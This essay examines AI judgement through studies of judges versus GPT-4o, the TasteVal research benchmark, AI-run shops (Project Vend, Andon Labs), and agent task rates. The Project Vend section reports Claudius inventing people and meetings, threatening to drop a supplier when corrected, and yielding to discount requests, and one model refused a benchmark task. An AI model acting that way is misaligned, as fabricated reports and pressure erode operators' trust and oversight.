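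## Judgement in court and in research

Someone who has read a situation correctly still has to decide what to do about it. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, distinguished two kinds of intelligence involved in such decisions. Reckoning is calculation in a broad sense, at which computers excel, and it covers both the hand-written programs of early AI and trained neural networks. Judgement is what he thought machines lack. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarises his account of it as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. (He is not the Barry Smith who writes with Landgrebe.)

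### What judgement requires

In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Cantwell Smith argued that a system with judgement must know that its picture of the world can differ from the world, defer to the world when the two conflict, and care about getting things right. Suppose a satnav directs a driver over a bridge that a flood has washed away. The satnav has calculated correctly from its map, but the driver brakes because she knows the map is supposed to match the road and she cares about not driving into a river.

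Cantwell Smith thought neural networks had one great advantage over early AI because nobody has to divide the world into tidy objects before using them. But he held that they still only process representations, with no commitment to whether they are true. He took up the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. His conclusion covered methods developed or proposed by 2019, so it leaves open whether some other kind of machine could have judgement.

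It is hard to say what evidence would count against him. If judgement requires commitment, no test score can establish it, because a system that only reckons might give the same answers. But his account also suggests that a system that never checks its picture of the world against the world itself should do badly when the categories or goals it was given don't suit the case. If machines reliably noticed such cases and adjusted their approach, he would be wrong about what reckoning can achieve, even if he were right that the machines did not care. GPT-6 Astra did a little of this when it checked its model of a maze game against what happened on the screen.

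*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a critical essay on the book, calls this conception of judgement highly idealised. The essay argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence but is less helpful than Cantwell Smith supposed in deciding when to use AI. People often fall short of the ideal too.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal to decide, closely based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had led an army that supplied ammunition, fuel and officers to a separate force in Bosnia, although he knew this force was killing civilians. A trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting that force's crimes. The one legal question in the appeal was whether help counts as aiding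 a crime only if it is specifically directed at that crime. The prosecution agreed that if so, he had to go free.

The judges had 50 minutes to read the documents, reach a decision and explain it. Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied two things. One was the precedent, an earlier decision by the same tribunal. Some judges read a decision that discussed the "specific direction" requirement at length and rejected it, which supported the conviction. Others read a decision that dealt mainly with another matter but included the requirement in a definition, which gave weaker support for acquittal.

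The other was the defendant, and the experiment's *Online Appendix* shows both versions. Ante Horvat is a Croat who later helps lead a reconciliation commission, and his lawyers' brief expresses deep regret at the bloodshed. Borislav Vuković is a Serb who later chairs a nationalist party, and his brief expresses no regret. Both gave essentially the same help to the force in Bosnia.

Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the judges were much more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, with a gap of 45% between the two rates. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention what the defendant was like. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) reported in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*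 that 91 students from elite US law schools did the opposite with the same case.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model decided much as the students had.

| | Effect of the precedent | Effect of the defendant's character |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| US law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

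The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about eight judges for each combination of precedent and defendant. However, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, found much the same pattern among 299 judges in seven countries. Outside the United States, some of these judges read a disguised version of the real tribunal's ruling on the same facts, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. Even so, the effect of precedent was barely detectable and was estimated to be smaller than that of the defendant's character.

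### Asking the model to decide as judges do

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they told it in one prompt to consider sympathy and asked it in another to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither prompt worked. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

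Asking for a prediction is the most informative of these attempts, because a prediction can be checked whatever one's view of good judging. GPT-4o got it wrong, as the law professors had. In a 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that GPT-4o erred because models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judges' opinions. If judges respond to sympathy but write about precedent, a model that learns from their opinions will learn to follow precedent.

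This is a good example of step 2 of the critics' argument, that fitted systems can reuse only the contexts represented in their data. Saba worried about facts that people leave out because everyone knows them. Judges may leave out the influence of sympathy because admitting it would look improper, and a larger collection of opinions would have the same gap. But other texts, including the studies by Spamann and his colleagues, describe this influence, so a model could learn about it from them.

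A few unsuccessful prompts cannot show that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, although the summary of *Judge AI* suggests that it is. A newer experiment also counts against this claim. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors with varied profiles in controversial criminal cases, mostly American. The researchers changed the defendant's background and added emotional statements. The simulated jurors tended to keep their first impressions, a defendant's statement could help or hurt the defendant, and political ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced decisions.

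Models can respond to who the defendant is, at least in the role of juror. The difference between the roles may be partly reasonable, because a juror has to decide whether to believe a defendant, while the judges in the appeal were given agreed facts and a question of law. But affinity is a poor reason for a verdict in either role, and these models had acquired people's biases along with their sensitivity. The simulation also left out cross-examination and discussion among the jurors, either of which might have changed the verdicts.

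Posner and Saran later tested a newer model, GPT-5, on another case that judges had already decided. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges a car accident case in which the applicable law was either a firm rule or a looser standard. A rule may, for instance, apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard may favour the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. Posner said in his lecture that the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made mistakes of fact or law. GPT-5 applied the law with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

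Sympathy therefore does not seem to explain why these judges departed from the law. Some may have been using the discretion a loose standard gives them, so not every departure was necessarily an error. That defence is much weaker under a firm rule.

### Did the model miss something?

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness in the war-crimes case is a strength, because a judge who can depart from a rule can avoid a bad outcome that the rule's drafters did not foresee. On this reading, GPT-4o was given the facts about the defendant but could not identify them as relevant. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor who discussed the study in 2025, quote its argument that GPT-4o decided as students do, so it must be worse than professional judges unless students are better than professionals.

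That argument is weak, because professionals can be better overall without being better in every respect. An experienced driver is usually safer than a learner but may signal less often. Horvat and Vuković also differ in remorse, politics and nationality all at once, so the experiment cannot separate judges who were moved by remorse, which might have been wise, from judges who were moved by nationality, which would be prejudice.

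On the other reading, GPT-4o was right to ignore the defendant's character. Spamann and colleagues note that it is strictly irrelevant to whether he committed a crime, though a court may consider it when setting the sentence. A judge who thinks a remorseful man deserves mercy can therefore give him a shorter sentence without letting his character affect the decision on guilt. The judges are also open to criticism because none of them gave the defendant's character as a reason, when they could have defended it if they thought it was a good one.

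Norton described how judges can take account of context without changing the verdict. If the law compelled her to set a bad precedent, she said, she would hold her nose "and do it". But she might add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider, and she often warns lawyers beforehand that they may regret the result and should settle.

A better test of context would cover both the verdict and the sentence. Remorse should not change the verdict but may properly reduce the sentence. A judge who let it influence both would be applying it too widely. A model that always ignored remorse would miss its relevance to sentencing, but a test of verdicts alone could not distinguish that model from one that adjusts to the legal context.

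Sentences have no agreed right answer either, so researchers have to choose a standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence. Every model it tested came closer to this average than the judges typically did, which the paper interprets as a sign that well-prompted models can be more accurate. Suppose four judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. The average is 5 years, and the judges are on average 2 years away from it. A model that gives 5 years would score better than all of them. But if the judge who chose 2 years had noticed something important that the others missed, this method would count the best decision as one of the two worst.

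Researchers who use people's moral judgements as the standard face a similar difficulty, because a model that matches people perfectly will also match their inconsistency. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a 2019 experiment about a man and a woman who have both performed surgery. Person X says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. In the original, 93% of people thought the two equally likely to be doctors, and people rated Person X as unfair and inaccurate. Claude and GPT-4o also rated Person X poorly. Claude mostly gave the lowest possible rating, while GPT-4o's ratings varied more. People often called the remark "sexist", whereas the models' explanations used drier words such as "outdated". The "hypocrisy" in the title is that people make the same kind of inference that they condemn in others.

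Posner and Saran acknowledge in *Judge AI* that whether the model was the better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions legal scholars have debated for centuries. The experiments support step 1 of the critics' argument in one respect, since judges evidently respond to more of a situation than they admit in their reasoning. The experiments do not show that this improves the judges' decisions.

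### Research judgement with a score

Scientists also need judgement to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a result means anything. Anthropic's TASTE tests a model's research judgement by checking whether it agrees with experienced researchers about 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The company estimates that researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. As with the judges' average sentence, a model would lose marks for correctly favouring an unpopular proposal.

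*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores results instead. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can train on them. In each task, whoever plays the researcher must design experiments that improve a measurable result, such as a trained model's performance on data held back for the final test.

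To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn held most other things fixed. They supplied the research problem. The researcher described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. This agent was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours in total.

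The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They received 4 to 16 hours of paid time to read about the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure was

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours to reach a score / model's processor hours to reach the same score

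Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's typical performance with the best human attempt at each task, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the experts.

The figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers differed enormously between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn combined them with a geometric mean, so a model that is ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another gets √(10 · 0.5) ≈ 2.2. A model can therefore average above 1 without being more efficient than the expert on every task. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though its multiplier was almost the same, 2.25, when everyone was scored on the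 other seven.

Efficiency has improved much faster than the final results. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Final scores, regardless of how much computing a model used, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

An experiment in TasteVal either improves the result or does not, so the test does not depend on a prior view of good judgement, as the court experiments do. TasteVal counts against any claim that trained systems cannot decide well what to try next. Cantwell Smith could still call this reckoning, because someone else chose the problem and defined success. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not test whether systems can pick problems worth solving, and that frontier research rarely has such a clean measure of progress.

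To partly test how the models do without a known scoring method, the researchers hid it for four tasks and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with people is also unfair to the models, because the experts never had to work with the scoring hidden. Both models responded sensibly by building their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Working out what a task is about is part of redefining context, and Opus 5 seems to have done it better.

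People were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. Repeating the same training run gives slightly different scores by chance. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

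The models succeeded without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model with web access to classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions by how much they owed to published work. The more efficient attempts more often combined or modified known methods instead of adjusting settings, but none had a main component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' solutions.

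## Long jobs in changing conditions

Every attempt in TasteVal ended within five days and had a measurable result to aim for. Jobs that last for weeks test something different, because the situation can change during the work, and a worker who has misread it may get only small hints of the mistake, many days apart. The neighbour on Anna's stairs could correct a mistake with one look through a door, but a shopkeeper who is wrong about what customers want may need a month of poor sales to find out, and has to remember the early weeks well enough to notice the pattern.

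### Where new knowledge can go

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so the model has to store anything it learns on the job elsewhere. The simplest place is the prompt, which keeps earlier events word for word, so that attention can draw on any of them. But Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), puts the prompt limit for leading models at around a million tokens, and says it has been stuck there for a couple of years. A business that produces 50,000 tokens of messages, orders and reasoning a day would fill a prompt of that size in 20 days.

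The model can also save notes or summaries. These can last indefinitely, but whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later. If the neighbour had made a note while Anna's remark still seemed sarcastic, it would probably have read "Anna is annoyed that Ben is late" and left out the strain in her voice, which was really a sign of panic. A summary written under a mistaken view of the situation tends to keep the conclusion and leave out the evidence against it.

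Notes are also limited to what a model can put into words. Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of his own unpublished essay, and it correctly named him as the author but couldn't identify any feature that gave him away. People acquire such implicit knowledge all the time, as when a shopkeeper gets a feel for which customers will haggle. Lee argues that a model acquires it mainly in training, so an agent cannot learn from its own experiments as richly as a scientist does. The random-walk experiments showed that a model forms some new internal patterns as it reads a prompt, but these disappear with the prompt.

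The remaining option is to keep changing the weights, which can store patterns that nobody could write down. But the same weights also store everything else the model has learned, so new training can damage old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It could search the web, write to suppliers and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in a prompt. People from Andon Labs did the physical work. Claudius was told to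 make a profit, but it lost money.

Anthropic did not run the tests that would separate the causes of each error, but its descriptions often suggest one.

| What Claudius did | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| Turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online | Misread the situation |
| Charged $3 for cola beside a fridge where it was free, even after a customer objected | Misread the situation |
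| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | No view of costs, and no habit of checking |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Memory: invented a detail it should have looked up |
| Abolished discount codes, then brought them back within days | Memory, misreading or both |

The discounts are the hardest to classify. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced a plan to end the discounts, but it soon went back to offering them. It may have lost track of the decision, though it had a tool for recording decisions. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too willing to grant requests because it was trained as a helpful assistant. If so, a perfect record would not have been enough, because Claudius also had to recognise that the plan applied when someone sent a friendly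 message asking for a favour. Models that advised walking to the car wash had a similar problem.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal only after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. It wrote that they had told it somebody had altered it, as a joke, to think it was human.

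For most of a day, Claudius responded to evidence against its view of the situation by inventing more facts to defend that view. It returned to the correct view through another false story, which it saved in its notes. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but admits that the set-up was partly deceptive, since Claudius believed it was using email when it was using chat.

### More tools and more rules

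Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a shop that did much better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran it with a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks of selling at a loss largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius must research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Claudius could already do such research in the first phase, but it had lacked a prompt to do it at the right moment. Jo's instruction to set out the situation first had helped with the car wash question in much the same way.

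Anthropic also added a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. This is good evidence that poor memory wasn't the only cause of the first phase's discounts. The agents offered fewer discounts but, like a friend minding the shop, found other ways to be generous.

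Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, nobody can say how much each contributed. The staff had also grown tired of haggling and moved on to other tricks. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the idea until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law either. Later, in a vote on what to call the manager, someone proposed "Big Mihir", after an employee, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the company's actual chief executive. A human would be unlikely to make that mistake. A better memory would not have prevented it, because Claudius had confused a vote on a name with a vote on who should hold the job.

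The improvement also depended on fairly well-behaved customers. Wall Street Journal reporters whom Anthropic let test the system manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Even so, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that the office shop now ran so well it was a little boring, and that he doubted people could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and neither of Anthropic's reports compares Claudius with a human manager of the same shop.

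### A store and a café

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco with two human employees, a $100,000 budget and rent of $7,500 a month. Luna, an agent running on Claude, managed the shop. It recruited the staff and chose the stock, but it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports. It then contacted its employees and got one to come in.

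That lapse was easy to spot and fix, unlike the shop's main problem. When Good Morning America covered the shop, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and made $2,000 in sales. The other co-founder, Axel Backlund, said that Luna could do each separate task but that something "more strategic" might be missing. In September the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's summary of a visit there. The losses may not be good evidence of Luna's ability, because the founders had never expected the shop to make much money. If half of every sale were profit, it would have to sell $15,000 of books, candles and games a month just to pay the rent.

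Google's Gemini ran Andon Labs' café in Stockholm under the name Mona. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limit on prompt length, because Mona lost track of past orders once they no longer fitted in the prompt. Better records of past orders would fix this kind of error.

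They would not have stopped Mona from buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven until staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones kept spoiling, although the café needed tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Landymore lists the cans among the orders that the employee attributed to poor memory. In Andon Labs' account, however, Mona remembered that the fresh tomatoes were spoiling but chose a replacement that didn't suit the sandwiches.

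### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies now also measure how well their agents do everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

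The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Someone who monitors a run mostly knows in advance what trouble looks like, even if the run lasts for weeks. New serving code has to fit a large existing system, including decisions that nobody wrote down. This difference may explain part of the gap. If it does, length alone is a poor guide to how hard a job is for an agent.

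Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. People who learn what agents are good at will hand over more of those tasks, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the model. They may also become more ambitious, which would lower it. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents still lack "research taste". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

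These results are far below what benchmarks suggest. METR, which evaluates AI, measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In early 2026 the best model managed four-hour tasks at 80% success. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the limit on real work, at the same success rate, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give limits 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, for current models.

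Some of that gap comes from how people estimate the times. METR's estimates are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even if that accounts for a factor of ten, benchmark tasks still look three or four times more manageable than real ones. They have to be tidy enough for a program to mark, so they leave out much of the work of finding out what a task requires.

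### Problems that people have already framed

Two researchers who had championed general learning methods criticised current models on this point in 2025. In a September interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an intelligent agent must learn what will happen when it acts. He wanted systems that pursue goals and learn continually from the results, with no separate training phase. He expected them to overtake language models, much as his 2019 essay described general methods overtaking hand-built knowledge. His description fits text prediction better than later training, in which models do act and learn from the outcome. But he is right that most deployed models stop learning in this way once they are released.

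Ilya Sutskever, who had made the case for text prediction in 2023, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He compared such models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours. Claudius's return to discounts is the same sort of failure, though it happened over days rather than minutes.

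Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, places the weakness earlier, when the problem is chosen and framed. He lists 17 things that people contribute when a language model solves a problem, from the training data to the prompt, and one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its weights. He thinks a general intelligence would also have to frame problems itself.

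His example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one red square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, which makes it impossible to cover the board. Someone who sees this has redefined the context in a small way, from arranging dominoes to counting colours.

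Roitblat believed that current models could report such insights from the web but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer, or switch to an approach that nobody had designed into them. OpenAI has since published new results from its models on long-standing open problems in mathematics, which makes his claim about unsolved problems very hard to defend. His list is also weaker evidence than it seems, because evolution supplied the human brain's structure and we still credit people with their own ideas. His point about who frames the problem still holds, since people noticed what was going wrong at the shop and devised the new tools and rules. Human employees also work with procedures that somebody else wrote, but some of them would have suggested new ones after a month of losses.

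Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026) makes a more recent version of the criticism. It describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is an experiment from that summer, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a los científicos* (2026) gives the overall scores as 2 and 1 out of 6.

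The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They had AI reviews of their drafts containing many of the objections that the experts later made, but responded mostly by adding caveats. They stopped hours early with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could monitor the budget and had instructions to use it.

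Limits on memory and tools explain little of this failure, because the agents had the criticism in front of them and the means to act on it. It is the strongest evidence from these long jobs that models fail to revise their view of a situation. But the evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A single round of tests also cannot show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues will need the repeat tests they plan to run on newer models to show that.

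### Learning after deployment

Defenders can point out that much of what looks like an inability to learn on the job is poor record-keeping. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC's public games by changing only what the model kept between moves. They can also point to improvement over time, since OpenAI's agents failed at 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54% in October, and the office shop stopped losing money within a year. Naam replies that the length of real tasks that agents complete reliably has grown much more slowly than forecast, so the trend is real but benchmarks exaggerate its speed.

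Better records would still leave out whatever a model cannot put into words, so researchers are also trying to make weight updates safer. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts and then tested it on unrelated general knowledge. After ordinary training, its general knowledge score fell by 89%. When they updated only the parts of a special memory layer that the new facts used most, the score fell by 11% and the model learned the new facts just as well.

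In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model as its own teacher. One copy was given a worked demonstration in its prompt, and a second copy was trained to give the same responses without it. This moves what the model learned from the prompt into its weights. The second copy learned new skills better than a model trained directly on the demonstrations, forgot much less, and could add several skills one after another. These experiments make forgetting look like an engineering problem, but they do not yet show a model improving over months in a job where the goal is unclear.

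Such a model would also need the right feedback to learn from. Claudius's customers were delighted with their discounts, so if it had updated its weights to please them, it would have discounted even more. Profit would be a better measure, but it is known only later, and a month of poor profit does not show which of several hundred decisions caused it.
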